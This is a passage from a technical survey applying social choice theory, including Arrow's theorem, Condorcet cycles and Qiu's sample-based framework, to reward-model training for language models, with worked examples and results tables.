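Dong and colleagues also study training the representation and the reward together while the responses shift toward those with high rewards. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. In a synthetic test of ten rounds, the total excess loss and the embedding error grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on d.

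### A cycle is not Arrow's theorem

Dong and colleagues cite Arrow for the claim that no scalar reward can consistently combine judgments that form a cycle. This obstacle is Condorcet's paradox, which arises within a single set of pooled win rates. Arrow's theorem concerns how a rule behaves across different profiles of individual preferences, and their proof does not use his independence condition.

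A procedure can return a social ordering even when the majorities form a cycle, since a three-way tie is an ordering. The cycle only prevents the ordering from agreeing with every majority. A procedure is still subject to Arrow's theorem when there is no cycle. The five annotators' majorities formed none, yet fitting rewards to their labels violated independence. The agreement cost can also be positive without a Condorcet cycle. With the 10% labeling error, the five annotators' log odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to about 2.2, while an exact fit requires a sum of zero.

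A coarse representation that hides a cycle doesn't solve Arrow's problem either. It ties A and C even when everyone prefers A to C, so the procedure violates the Pareto condition.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that one can interpret a reward model as a social welfare function, but that their requirement differs from Arrow's. They require that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. If people are not evenly split on any pair, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Their summary of Arrow's theorem wrongly lists non-imposition, nondictatorship and independence as incompatible. A rule that always reverses person 1's ranking meets all three, but the Pareto condition excludes it.

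### How likely are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three annotators, each of whom draws a strict ranking independently from the same distribution. In one version, every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. The chance of at least one Condorcet cycle among n responses is then at least

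1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂ that do not depend on the number of annotators.

Cycles are uncommon with three responses. Three annotators can strictly rank them in 216 different combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues get about 6% in a simulation that varies the share of the population holding each ranking. Cycles are more likely in longer lists. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, and under impartial culture each triple has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one is at least 43%. With 100 responses, it is at least 84%.

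The other version, the Luce model, allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a weight between two fixed positive limits. An annotator ranks the responses by drawing the first with probability proportional to its weight, then drawing the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The bound has the same form, but its constants now depend on the weight limits and the number of annotators.

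This result shows that cycles become certain as the number of responses grows, although Dong and colleagues cite it as showing this for a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators can make cycles less likely. Under the Luce model, choices between two responses follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the weights as strengths, so a reward model could represent the population's win rates perfectly. If the weights on a fixed list all differ, then once enough people have ranked the list, the majority will prefer the higher-weighted response in every pair, and cycles will disappear. The cycles in this version of the theorem therefore come from asking a limited number of people about many responses of similar quality.

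Under impartial culture, which assumes that annotators rank at random, adding annotators doesn't help because every expected win rate is 50%. But most real annotators would rank a correct answer above gibberish. Cycles affect the loss only if they occur among the responses that developers compare, which for InstructGPT were four to nine per prompt.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. The log odds of their choices had a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would explain, so no set of scores fits them exactly. This is weaker than finding a Condorcet cycle. The paper shows that uneven attention could have the same effect. If people judge B against C carefully but A against C carelessly, every majority can be correct while the log odds still don't sum to zero. In the paper's example,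 the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks B above A, although A is better and wins the majority. The alternatives in Chatbot Arena are also language models, not responses to one prompt, so the finding doesn't show how often cycles occur in training data for reward models.

### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

If a reward model can give each response any score, Bradley-Terry fitting respects unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when the reward must be a weighted sum of given features. Their proof covers a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic and hinge losses.

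The construction starts with three responses and adds a near-copy of each. Here is a version with five annotators:

| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.53 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.31 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.29 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.02 |

Three annotators weight the features by (1, 4), so they rank the responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The other two use weights of (−1, 0), so they rank the responses C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. All five prefer C′ to C. But when every pair counts equally, the weights that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss are about (0.22, 0.09), which rank C above C′.

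The annotators disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs, and most of those pairs differ far more in their features than C and C′ do. To rank C′ above C, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would worsen the fit on the other pairs more than it improved the fit on this one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains the failure as a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights small, and comparisons that are more frequent or involve larger differences have more influence over how the loss allocates that budget. A reward model that could score each response freely could raise the score of C′ without changing the others.

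Ge and colleagues prove the general result by moving the copies closer and closer to the originals, so that the best weights approach those for the three original responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that one set of weights in the published proof is wrong, though the theorem still holds. Ge and colleagues assign the majority the weights (1, 1), which would rank C above C′. The version above uses (1, 4), which avoids this problem.

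A linear reward with the majority's own weights would respect the unanimous preference in this example. The failure therefore comes from the loss, because a different linear reward minimizes it.

Replacing the labels with majority votes ensures that the fit returns the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it, but it doesn't prevent Pareto violations. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the direction of each majority and must return a linear ranking violates the Pareto condition at some profile. They propose a rule that also uses unanimous preferences. It gives first place to the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put first without overruling a unanimous preference, and fills the remaining places in the same way. This rule meets the Pareto condition if each annotator's ranking is itself linear in the features.

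A more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that the Pareto condition can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. For degree k, the proof uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree ten. The condition can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights.

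This matters more when voters agree more often. Large groups of human annotators rarely all agree, so *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats written principles as the voters instead. If the principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, a Pareto failure means that the less helpful and more harmful of two responses can get the higher reward.

### Better comparisons, or a reward with some slack

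The same paper shows that developers could restore the Pareto condition by changing which comparisons they collect. Suppose the difference u between two responses' features always has the same length and is equally likely to point in any direction. For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows why this works. Scale each annotator's weights to length one and call them vᵢ. The loss on one label is

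log(2 cosh(θ·u/2)) − s(θ·u)/2

where θ·u is the difference in reward and s is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 otherwise. Averaged over all directions, the cosh term depends only on the length of θ. The other term is lowest, for a given length, when θ points the same way as the average of the vᵢ. If every annotator prefers y to z, this average does too.

The fitted reward model can still rank two responses against the majority's preference. Suppose two annotators have weights (1, 0) and a third has (−0.6, 0.8), so the fitted weights are proportional to their sum, (1.4, 0.8). Response y is 1 higher than z on the first feature and 2 lower on the second. Two of the three annotators prefer y, but the fitted model scores z higher, because y's score minus z's is proportional to 1.4 − 1.6, which is negative.

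Independence also fails. If the third annotator's weights change to (0.6, 0.8), this person still prefers z to y, and the other two still prefer y. But the sum is now (2.6, 0.8), and the fit ranks y above z. With uniform comparisons, the procedure therefore meets the Pareto condition but not independence, as it did with unrestricted scores.

Real responses won't differ equally in every direction. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* suggests that developers could approximate this uniformity by selecting comparisons or by giving some more weight in the loss. The theorem covers only the uniform case, so it does not show how close the approximation needs to be.

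*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* relaxes the reward instead, by adding a separate correction, or slack, to each response:

reward of c = θ·x_c + ε_c

where x_c is the response's features and ε_c its slack. For the responses at 0, 1 and 2, a slack of 1.001 on the middle one puts it first, which no linear reward could do. The method finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous preference, and as many majority preferences as cycles allow, holds by a margin η. For m responses, the total never needs to exceed η⌊m²/4⌋, because one could set all the weights to zero and use slack alone to space the responses η apart. With ten responses and a margin of 0.01, that is 0.25. Some profiles need at least half of this maximum.

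Slack is specific to each response, so a new response is scored with the weights θ alone, and those scores may again contradict a unanimous preference. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty when the linear part alone fails to reach the margin on a comparison. The paper tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine study, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 questions and used 768 features to describe the 2,000 statements.

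| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

All the figures cover only the linear part. They measure agreement with the rankings used for fitting, so they don't show how well the weights would rank new statements. The comparison on majority preferences also favors the slack methods, because they are designed to follow majorities and Bradley-Terry fitting is not.

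### Does a smaller range disqualify the procedure?

A reward model that can produce only 90 rankings of ten responses can still be a social welfare function, since even a rule that always returns the same ranking is one.

The smaller range does affect which conditions a procedure can meet. If annotators may rank responses in any way, a fixed representation can make the Pareto condition unattainable under every loss. For example, if three responses lie on a line in feature space and every annotator ranks the middle one first, no linear reward can rank it first too. If annotators' preferences are linear in the same features as the reward, Ge and colleagues' rule meets the condition, but training with standard losses can still violate it.

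A procedure that violates the Pareto condition falls outside Arrow's impossibility result, but this one can still violate independence. For three responses that don't lie on a line, two features are enough to give them any scores. The linear fit then follows the Borda count, which violates independence, just as an unrestricted fit does. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum therefore leaves the procedure a social welfare function, but a worse one, because it can violate both Pareto and independence.

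## Does Arrow's theorem still hold for a rule that sees only a sample?

Arrow's function takes every individual's ranking as input. Developers train a reward model on some people's labels for some prompts and rely on it to fit everyone else. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) adapted Arrow's framework to such samples and proved that a version of the impossibility theorem still holds when the sample is large enough.

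### Qiu's framework

Qiu considers a set of issues, each with N possible outcomes. Every person has a strict ranking of the outcomes of each issue. Each record in a sample comes from drawing an issue at random, then a person at random, and noting how that person ranks that issue's outcomes. A mechanism turns a finite sample into a collective ranking for every issue, including issues that were never drawn. Qiu's examples include jury trials, legislatures and the training of language models.

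| Qiu's term | Meaning | Counterpart in reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A question with N outcomes to rank | A prompt with N responses |
| Saliency distribution | The chance of drawing each issue | How often each prompt appears in the data |
| Population | A probability distribution over people's full sets of rankings | The people whose preferences the model should reflect |
| Sample | Randomly drawn pairs of an issue and one person's ranking | The preference dataset |
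| Candidate space | The sets of collective rankings that the mechanism may return | The sets of rankings that the reward model can produce |
| Mechanism | A map from samples to candidates | The training procedure |

For language models, Qiu uses policies rather than reward models as the candidates, but the definitions work for either. The records are anonymous, so a mechanism cannot detect whether two of them came from the same person.

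### How large a sample has to be

Suppose that every issue has just two outcomes. A candidate's sample agreement is the share of recorded answers that it matches. Its population agreement is the share it would match if everyone answered everything, with issues weighted by saliency. Qiu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, these two numbers differ by at most ε for every candidate at once, provided that

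|S| ≥ (c/ε²) × V × [log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

Here |S| is the number of records and c is an unspecified constant. V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the candidate space, which is the largest number of issues on which the candidates include every possible combination of answers.

The bound has to cover every candidate at once because a mechanism that picks the best match to the sample may pick one that matched by luck. When the bound holds, the best candidate for the sample has a population agreement within 2ε of the highest possible, since agreement changes by at most ε in going from the population to the sample and by at most ε in going back.

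A linear reward with 768 features has a VC dimension of at most 768. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound requires about 3.9 million × c labels. A network with all its weights trained has a far larger VC dimension, so the bound is of little practical use for such a network.

The draws must also be independent. When one of InstructGPT's contractors ranked nine responses, the ranking gave 36 comparisons but only one independent draw. Any guarantee applies only to the population the annotators came from, so a sample of 40 contractors offers none about the public.

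For issues with more than two outcomes, Qiu considers mechanisms that score how well a candidate matches each recorded ranking and choose the candidate with the highest average score. If the score is the number of pairs in the same order, this is the Kemeny rule. For a finite number of issues, |I|, a sufficient sample size is

|S| ≥ (c/ε²) × [|I| × N log N + log(1/δ)]

With nine responses, N log N is about 20, so the bound requires roughly 20c/ε² rankings per prompt, however many prompts there are. OpenAI collected one ranking per prompt for InstructGPT. Learning from such a dataset depends on what different prompts have in common, which this version of the bound doesn't take into account.

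These bounds concern how well a fit to the sample carries over to the population. They don't address whether matching as many labels as possible is a good way to combine preferences, which is the question Arrow's conditions raise.

### Arrow's conditions, with high probability

Any sample can mislead, so Qiu requires each condition to hold only with high probability, meaning a probability of at least

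1 − e^(−Ω(|S|))

where Ω(|S|) stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to the sample. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would make the bound negative.) The rate comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If 60% of people prefer A to B, for example, the chance that A fails to win a majority among n randomly chosen people is at most e^(−0.02n). That is about 14% for 100 people and 0.005% for 500.

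When the mechanism may return any combination of rankings, the three conditions are:

- Probabilistic Pareto efficiency: if the whole population prefers A to B, the mechanism ranks A above B with high probability.
- Weak probabilistic independence: if two populations differ on only one issue, and the same share of each prefers A to B there, the mechanism ranks A against B in the same way for both with high probability.
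- Weak probabilistic convergence: if the population is not evenly split between A and B, there is one ranking of the pair that the mechanism returns with high probability.

Qiu's theorem is that no mechanism meets all three for every population when issues have at least three outcomes.

The proof turns any such mechanism into one of Arrow's social welfare functions. It replaces each of the five annotators from earlier sections with a fifth of a large population, all of whom share that annotator's ranking. Five is odd, so the population never splits evenly on a pair, and convergence makes the mechanism settle on a single ranking as the sample grows. This works for every profile of five strict rankings, so the mechanism defines a function on those profiles. The function inherits the Pareto and independence conditions and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, no such function can exist.

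Qiu doesn't need to assume nondictatorship because the records are anonymous. Two groups of equal size are interchangeable, so if one could always impose its view of A and B, the other could too, but they can't both succeed when they disagree. This argument covers any group smaller than half the population. Qiu states it as a lemma about all mechanisms, but the lemma also needs convergence. If a mechanism copies one randomly drawn ranking, a group making up 40% of the population always has at least a 40% chance of getting its way, so nobody can overrule it with high probability. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes convergence.

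The copying mechanism also shows why convergence is necessary. It satisfies unanimity, and its chance of ranking A above B equals the share of people who prefer A to B, regardless of where they rank C. But if that share is 60%, the mechanism ranks B above A 40% of the time, even with a million records. Arrow didn't need a convergence condition because his function returns one ordering for each profile.

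The more sensible reading of Qiu's independence condition is that the probabilities of the results must match, and on that reading only convergence excludes copying. Read literally, the condition compares the results from two samples, so it too would exclude copying if the samples were drawn separately. But it would then also exclude majority voting on an evenly split pair, and Qiu uses majority voting as an example that satisfies a version of the condition.

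The theorem describes what happens as the number of records on each issue grows. But developers often enlarge a dataset by adding prompts, with one label for each pair of responses. The sample for any one prompt then stays small, and Qiu's conditions don't restrict what a mechanism does with a small sample.

### When the mechanism cannot return every ranking

A reward model may be unable to produce some combinations of rankings, so Qiu also proves a theorem for restricted candidate spaces. The theorem uses privileged orderings. The ordering "A over B" is privileged if swapping A and B in any candidate that ranks B above A, while changing nothing else on this or any other issue, gives another candidate.

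An issue is cyclically privileged if these orderings form a loop of at least three outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Privilege is transitive, so both orders of every pair in the loop are privileged. The mechanism can then put those outcomes in any order without changing the rest of its answer.

The stronger theorem says that one cyclically privileged issue is enough for an impossibility. It restricts independence and convergence to pairs whose two orders are both privileged. The proof follows the group-splitting argument behind Arrow's theorem. Suppose two thirds of the population prefer A to B and one third prefer B to A. By convergence one side prevails, and it must be the two thirds, since no group smaller than half can dictate. Pareto and independence extend their power to every pair in the loop. Now suppose that people have these rankings:

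| Share of population | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | A | B | C |
| 4/9 | C | A | B |
| 3/9 | B | C | A |

The top two rows contain the two thirds who prefer A to B, so A ranks above B. Then either A ranks above C, or C ranks above B. In the first case the 2/9 have prevailed against everyone else, and in the second the 4/9 have. Each group is smaller than half, so both cases are impossible.

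Qiu also proves a partial converse. For any pattern of privileged orderings without such a loop, some candidate space has at least those privileges and a mechanism that meets all three conditions. It remains open whether every candidate space without a loop has such a mechanism.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, so a linear reward can rank them only A, B, C or C, B, A. Swapping A and C turns one ranking into the other, so both orders of that pair are privileged, but swapping A and B gives a ranking that no linear reward can produce. There is no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote between A and C meets all of Qiu's conditions. But that vote leaves B in the middle even when everybody ranks B first, because Qiu's Pareto condition compares only rankings that the mechanism can return.

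The theorem applies to some larger linear reward models but may not apply to others. As described earlier, a model with 768 features can produce every combination of rankings on 256 prompts with four responses each, provided the responses avoid coincidences in feature space. Every prompt is then cyclically privileged. When tens of thousands of prompts share the same weights, changing the ranking for one prompt will usually change others, and there may be no cyclically privileged prompt. In that case, the theorem leaves open whether a satisfactory mechanism exists.

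### Are pairwise labels yes-or-no issues?

Qiu treats each comparison in the preference labels used to train language models as a separate issue with only two outcomes. Arrow's independence condition imposes no constraint in this case, because there is no third outcome that could affect the comparison. Majority voting respects unanimity and lets no minority dictate the result, so the impossibility theorem does not seem to apply.

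But comparisons of responses to the same prompt are logically connected. Three responses, A, B and C, give three yes-or-no issues, one for each pair. These have eight combinations of strict answers, two of which are cycles. A reward model cannot produce a cycle, so its candidate space contains only the other six, one for each strict ranking of the responses.

Qiu's majority mechanism picks the candidate that matches the most labels. If each pair has equally many labels, this is again the Kemeny rule, and it breaks independence:

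| Share of people | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B | C, B, A |

In both populations, 60% prefer C to A. In population 1, 65% also prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, which makes a cycle. The best-matching ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority. In population 2, the majorities are consistent and give the ranking B, C, A. C has moved from below A to above it, although nobody changed their preference between the two.

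The theorem for three or more outcomes is therefore the relevant one for a reward model. The theorem assumes that each record is a full ranking, whereas an annotator may label only one pair. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a procedure that uses one pair from each ranking is still a mechanism that takes full rankings as input and ignores part of them.

Bradley-Terry learning breaks the independence condition. If developers use every pair in a sample of full rankings and add a small penalty on large rewards, the fitted rewards rank the responses by the sample's Borda count. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C, and the rest all rank them B, C, A in one case and B, A, C in the other. In both cases 60% prefer A to B, but the Borda count ranks B above A in the first case and A above B in the second.

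| Number of people sampled | Chance that B ranks above A if 40% rank B, C, A | Chance that A ranks above B if 40% rank B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% | 82% |
| 300 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

With more data, the two fits are more likely to rank A and B differently. Sampling noise partly hides the violation at 30 people but hardly hides it at 300.

Bradley-Terry learning can also fail to converge. If two thirds of people rank the responses A, B, C and one third rank them B, C, A, then A and B have equal Borda totals, even though A wins two thirds of their comparisons. Chance differences in the sample then put each of them first about half the time, however many people developers ask. Any change in the shares breaks the tie, so this failure is rare, whereas independence fails for a wide range of populations.

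### Social orderings chosen at random

If training depends on a random seed or a random choice of annotators, one profile produces a probability distribution over orderings. Barberá and Sonnenschein (1978), in *Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings*, and McLennan (1980), in *Randomized preference aggregation*, studied rules of this type.

Their independence condition requires the chance that A ranks above B to depend only on how individuals rank A against B. Sprumont's *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (2025) credits McLennan with showing that essentially only random dictatorships satisfy both this condition and unanimity. A random dictatorship picks one person, with fixed probabilities, and adopts that person's ranking. Qiu's copying mechanism is an example.

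This is a milder conclusion than Arrow's, since everyone can have the same chance of being picked as dictator. Allan Gibbard proved a related result: random dictatorships are the only randomized ways of choosing a winner that never reward lying and never choose an alternative when there is another that everyone prefers. Brandt, in a survey of randomized voting, describes this result as much more positive than its deterministic counterparts.

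Influence in a random dictatorship also adds up across voters, so a group whose members together have a 40% chance of being chosen as dictator can guarantee its shared preference on any pair with probability 40%. In *Collective Probabilistic Judgements*, Valenciano and Barbera (1983) studied rules that give a probability for each pair separately, and described conditions under which a group's combined power to stop one alternative from being declared worse than another is at most the sum of its members' powers.

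Randomness in the labels does not turn reward learning into a random dictatorship. In the earlier example, where one randomly chosen annotator labeled each pair, the fit placed A strictly above B 36% of the time. If annotators 4 and 5 rank the responses B, A, C instead of B, C, A, this rises to 60%. No annotator's preference between A and B changes, so the procedure violates even the probabilistic version of independence. It also violates unanimity, because the original example sometimes ends in a three-way tie although all five annotators prefer B to C.

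The result is different when one randomly chosen contractor ranks all the responses to a prompt. If the reward model reproduces that ranking, the procedure for that prompt is a random dictatorship, which meets both conditions. InstructGPT collected its data in a similar way, but the contractors may not have been assigned at random, and the reward model's shared weights let the labels on one prompt affect the scores on another.

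Developers who keep only pooled win rates cannot, in general, imitate a random dictatorship. In the two earlier populations where every win rate is 50%, everyone in one ranks B in the middle and everyone in the other ranks A in the middle. A random dictatorship would never put the middle response first, but developers can't tell from the win rates which response that is.

Sprumont studies rules that turn win rates into choice probabilities for every set of alternatives, and that choose between any two alternatives in proportion to their support. He proves that no such rule can both make the probabilities for a set depend only on the win rates within it and ensure that adding alternatives never raises an existing alternative's chance of being chosen.

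### How often must independence fail?

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule violates at least one of its conditions at some profile. If independence failed at one profile in a trillion, developers could ignore the failure. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) examines whether a rule that always gives an ordering and has no dictator could satisfy independence for most profiles.

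The first quantitative results dealt with the reverse case, in which a rule satisfies independence exactly and may produce cycles. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2001), in *A Fourier-Theoretic Perspective for the Condorcet Paradox and Arrow's Theorem*, gave a formula for how often the outcome is an ordering under impartial culture, where each voter independently has an equal chance of holding any of the six strict rankings of A, B and C. Let f be 1 if society ranks A above B and −1 if it ranks B above A. Define g in the same way for B against C, and h for C against A. The outcome is a cycle exactly when f, g and h are equal, so

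chance of a cycle = ¼ × (1 + E[fg] + E[gh] + E[hf])

where E stands for the average over random profiles. Under a dictatorship each of the three averages is −1/3, and the chance is zero. Under majority voting with many voters each is about −0.216, and the chance is 8.8%, as Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives.

Kalai considered rules that satisfy independence and, for any two alternatives, rank each above the other at exactly half of all profiles. If such a rule produces cycles at less than a fraction ε of profiles, it matches a single voter's ranking, or the reverse of that ranking, at all but a fraction Kε of profiles, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number of voters.

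Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, dropped the requirement of an even split and allowed any number of alternatives. Arrow's theorem alone guarantees a cycle at only one profile, and with 40 voters and three alternatives, the chance of drawing that profile is below 10⁻³¹. Mossel's theorem gives a minimum chance of a cycle that stays the same as voters are added, as long as the rule is a fixed distance ε from every dictatorship and no pair's ranking is nearly fixed in advance. This minimum, exp(−C/ε²¹), is extremely small. Keller's *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) improves it to the order of ε³.

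Reward models always give an ordering, so for them the question is how often independence fails. Mossel's 2020 notes include an argument by Noam Nisan that connects the two cases:

- Draw a random profile. Then draw another in which each person has the same preference between A and B, but everything else is random. Let η be the chance that the rule ranks A against B differently in the two profiles, and suppose it is no larger for the other pairs.
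- Build a new rule that ranks A against B as the original does in most profiles with the same individual preferences on that pair, and do the same for the other pairs. The new rule satisfies independence exactly.
- With three alternatives, the two rules differ at no more than a share 3η of profiles. The original never produces a cycle, so the new rule can do so only where they differ.
- If η is small enough, the quantitative theorem applies. The new rule, and therefore the original, must be close to one that satisfies independence and never produces a cycle. Every such rule has a dictator or always puts a particular alternative at the top or bottom.

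The Pareto condition alone does not exclude a rule whose ranking is almost always fixed. For example, a rule could return A, B, C unless every voter reverses the same pair in that ranking, in which case it uses the Borda count. This rule meets the Pareto condition, always gives an ordering and has no dictator. With 40 voters whose rankings are random, it departs from A, B, C at most about three times in a trillion, so it almost never violates independence.

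A Pareto rule that never produces a cycle must therefore be close to a dictatorship, have a nearly fixed ranking of some pair, or violate independence at a non-negligible share of profiles. The idealized Bradley-Terry procedure has no fixed rankings because it treats all responses alike, and with many annotators it is far from a dictatorship.

For three responses and many random voters, one can calculate η directly. Each voter adds one point to the Borda lead of whichever of A and B they prefer, or two points if they place C in between, which happens a third of the time. If everyone keeps their preference between A and B but places C afresh, the old and new leads have a correlation of 8/9. They favor different responses with probability

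arccos(8/9)/π ≈ 15%

Independence therefore fails about once in seven tries in this test. Other rules may do worse. Sana (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, scored voting rules on how nearly they meet independence and unanimity, and the Borda count consistently scored highest in both real and synthetic elections.

The same test would work on an actual training procedure. Developers could draw pairs of random label sets that agree on A against B, refit the rewards to each, and count how often the order of A and B reverses. With a thousand pairs, they could estimate η to within about two or three percentage points without searching every profile.

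### Annotators do not vote at random

Uniformly random votes are a poor description of annotators. Two people voting this way would agree on about half of all comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73%.

Enough agreement among annotators can prevent the violations. With m responses, each person who prefers A to B adds at least one point to A's Borda lead, and each person who prefers B subtracts at most m − 1. If more than (m − 1)/m of the annotators prefer A, it stays above B however the annotators rank the other responses. The threshold is two thirds for three responses and eight ninths for nine. If every pair of responses split the annotators 84 to 16, which would produce the contractors' rate of agreement, reversals would be impossible with up to six responses.

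Mossel extends the quantitative theorem to any distribution that gives every ranking positive probability. The minimum chance of a violation then depends on the distribution, and can be tiny if people mostly agree. Voters must still be independent, an assumption that *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) relaxes. Annotators who follow the same written instructions may well not be independent.

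But 73% is an average over many prompts. Independence is most likely to fail on the prompts that divide annotators, where the assumption of random voting is also closer to the truth.
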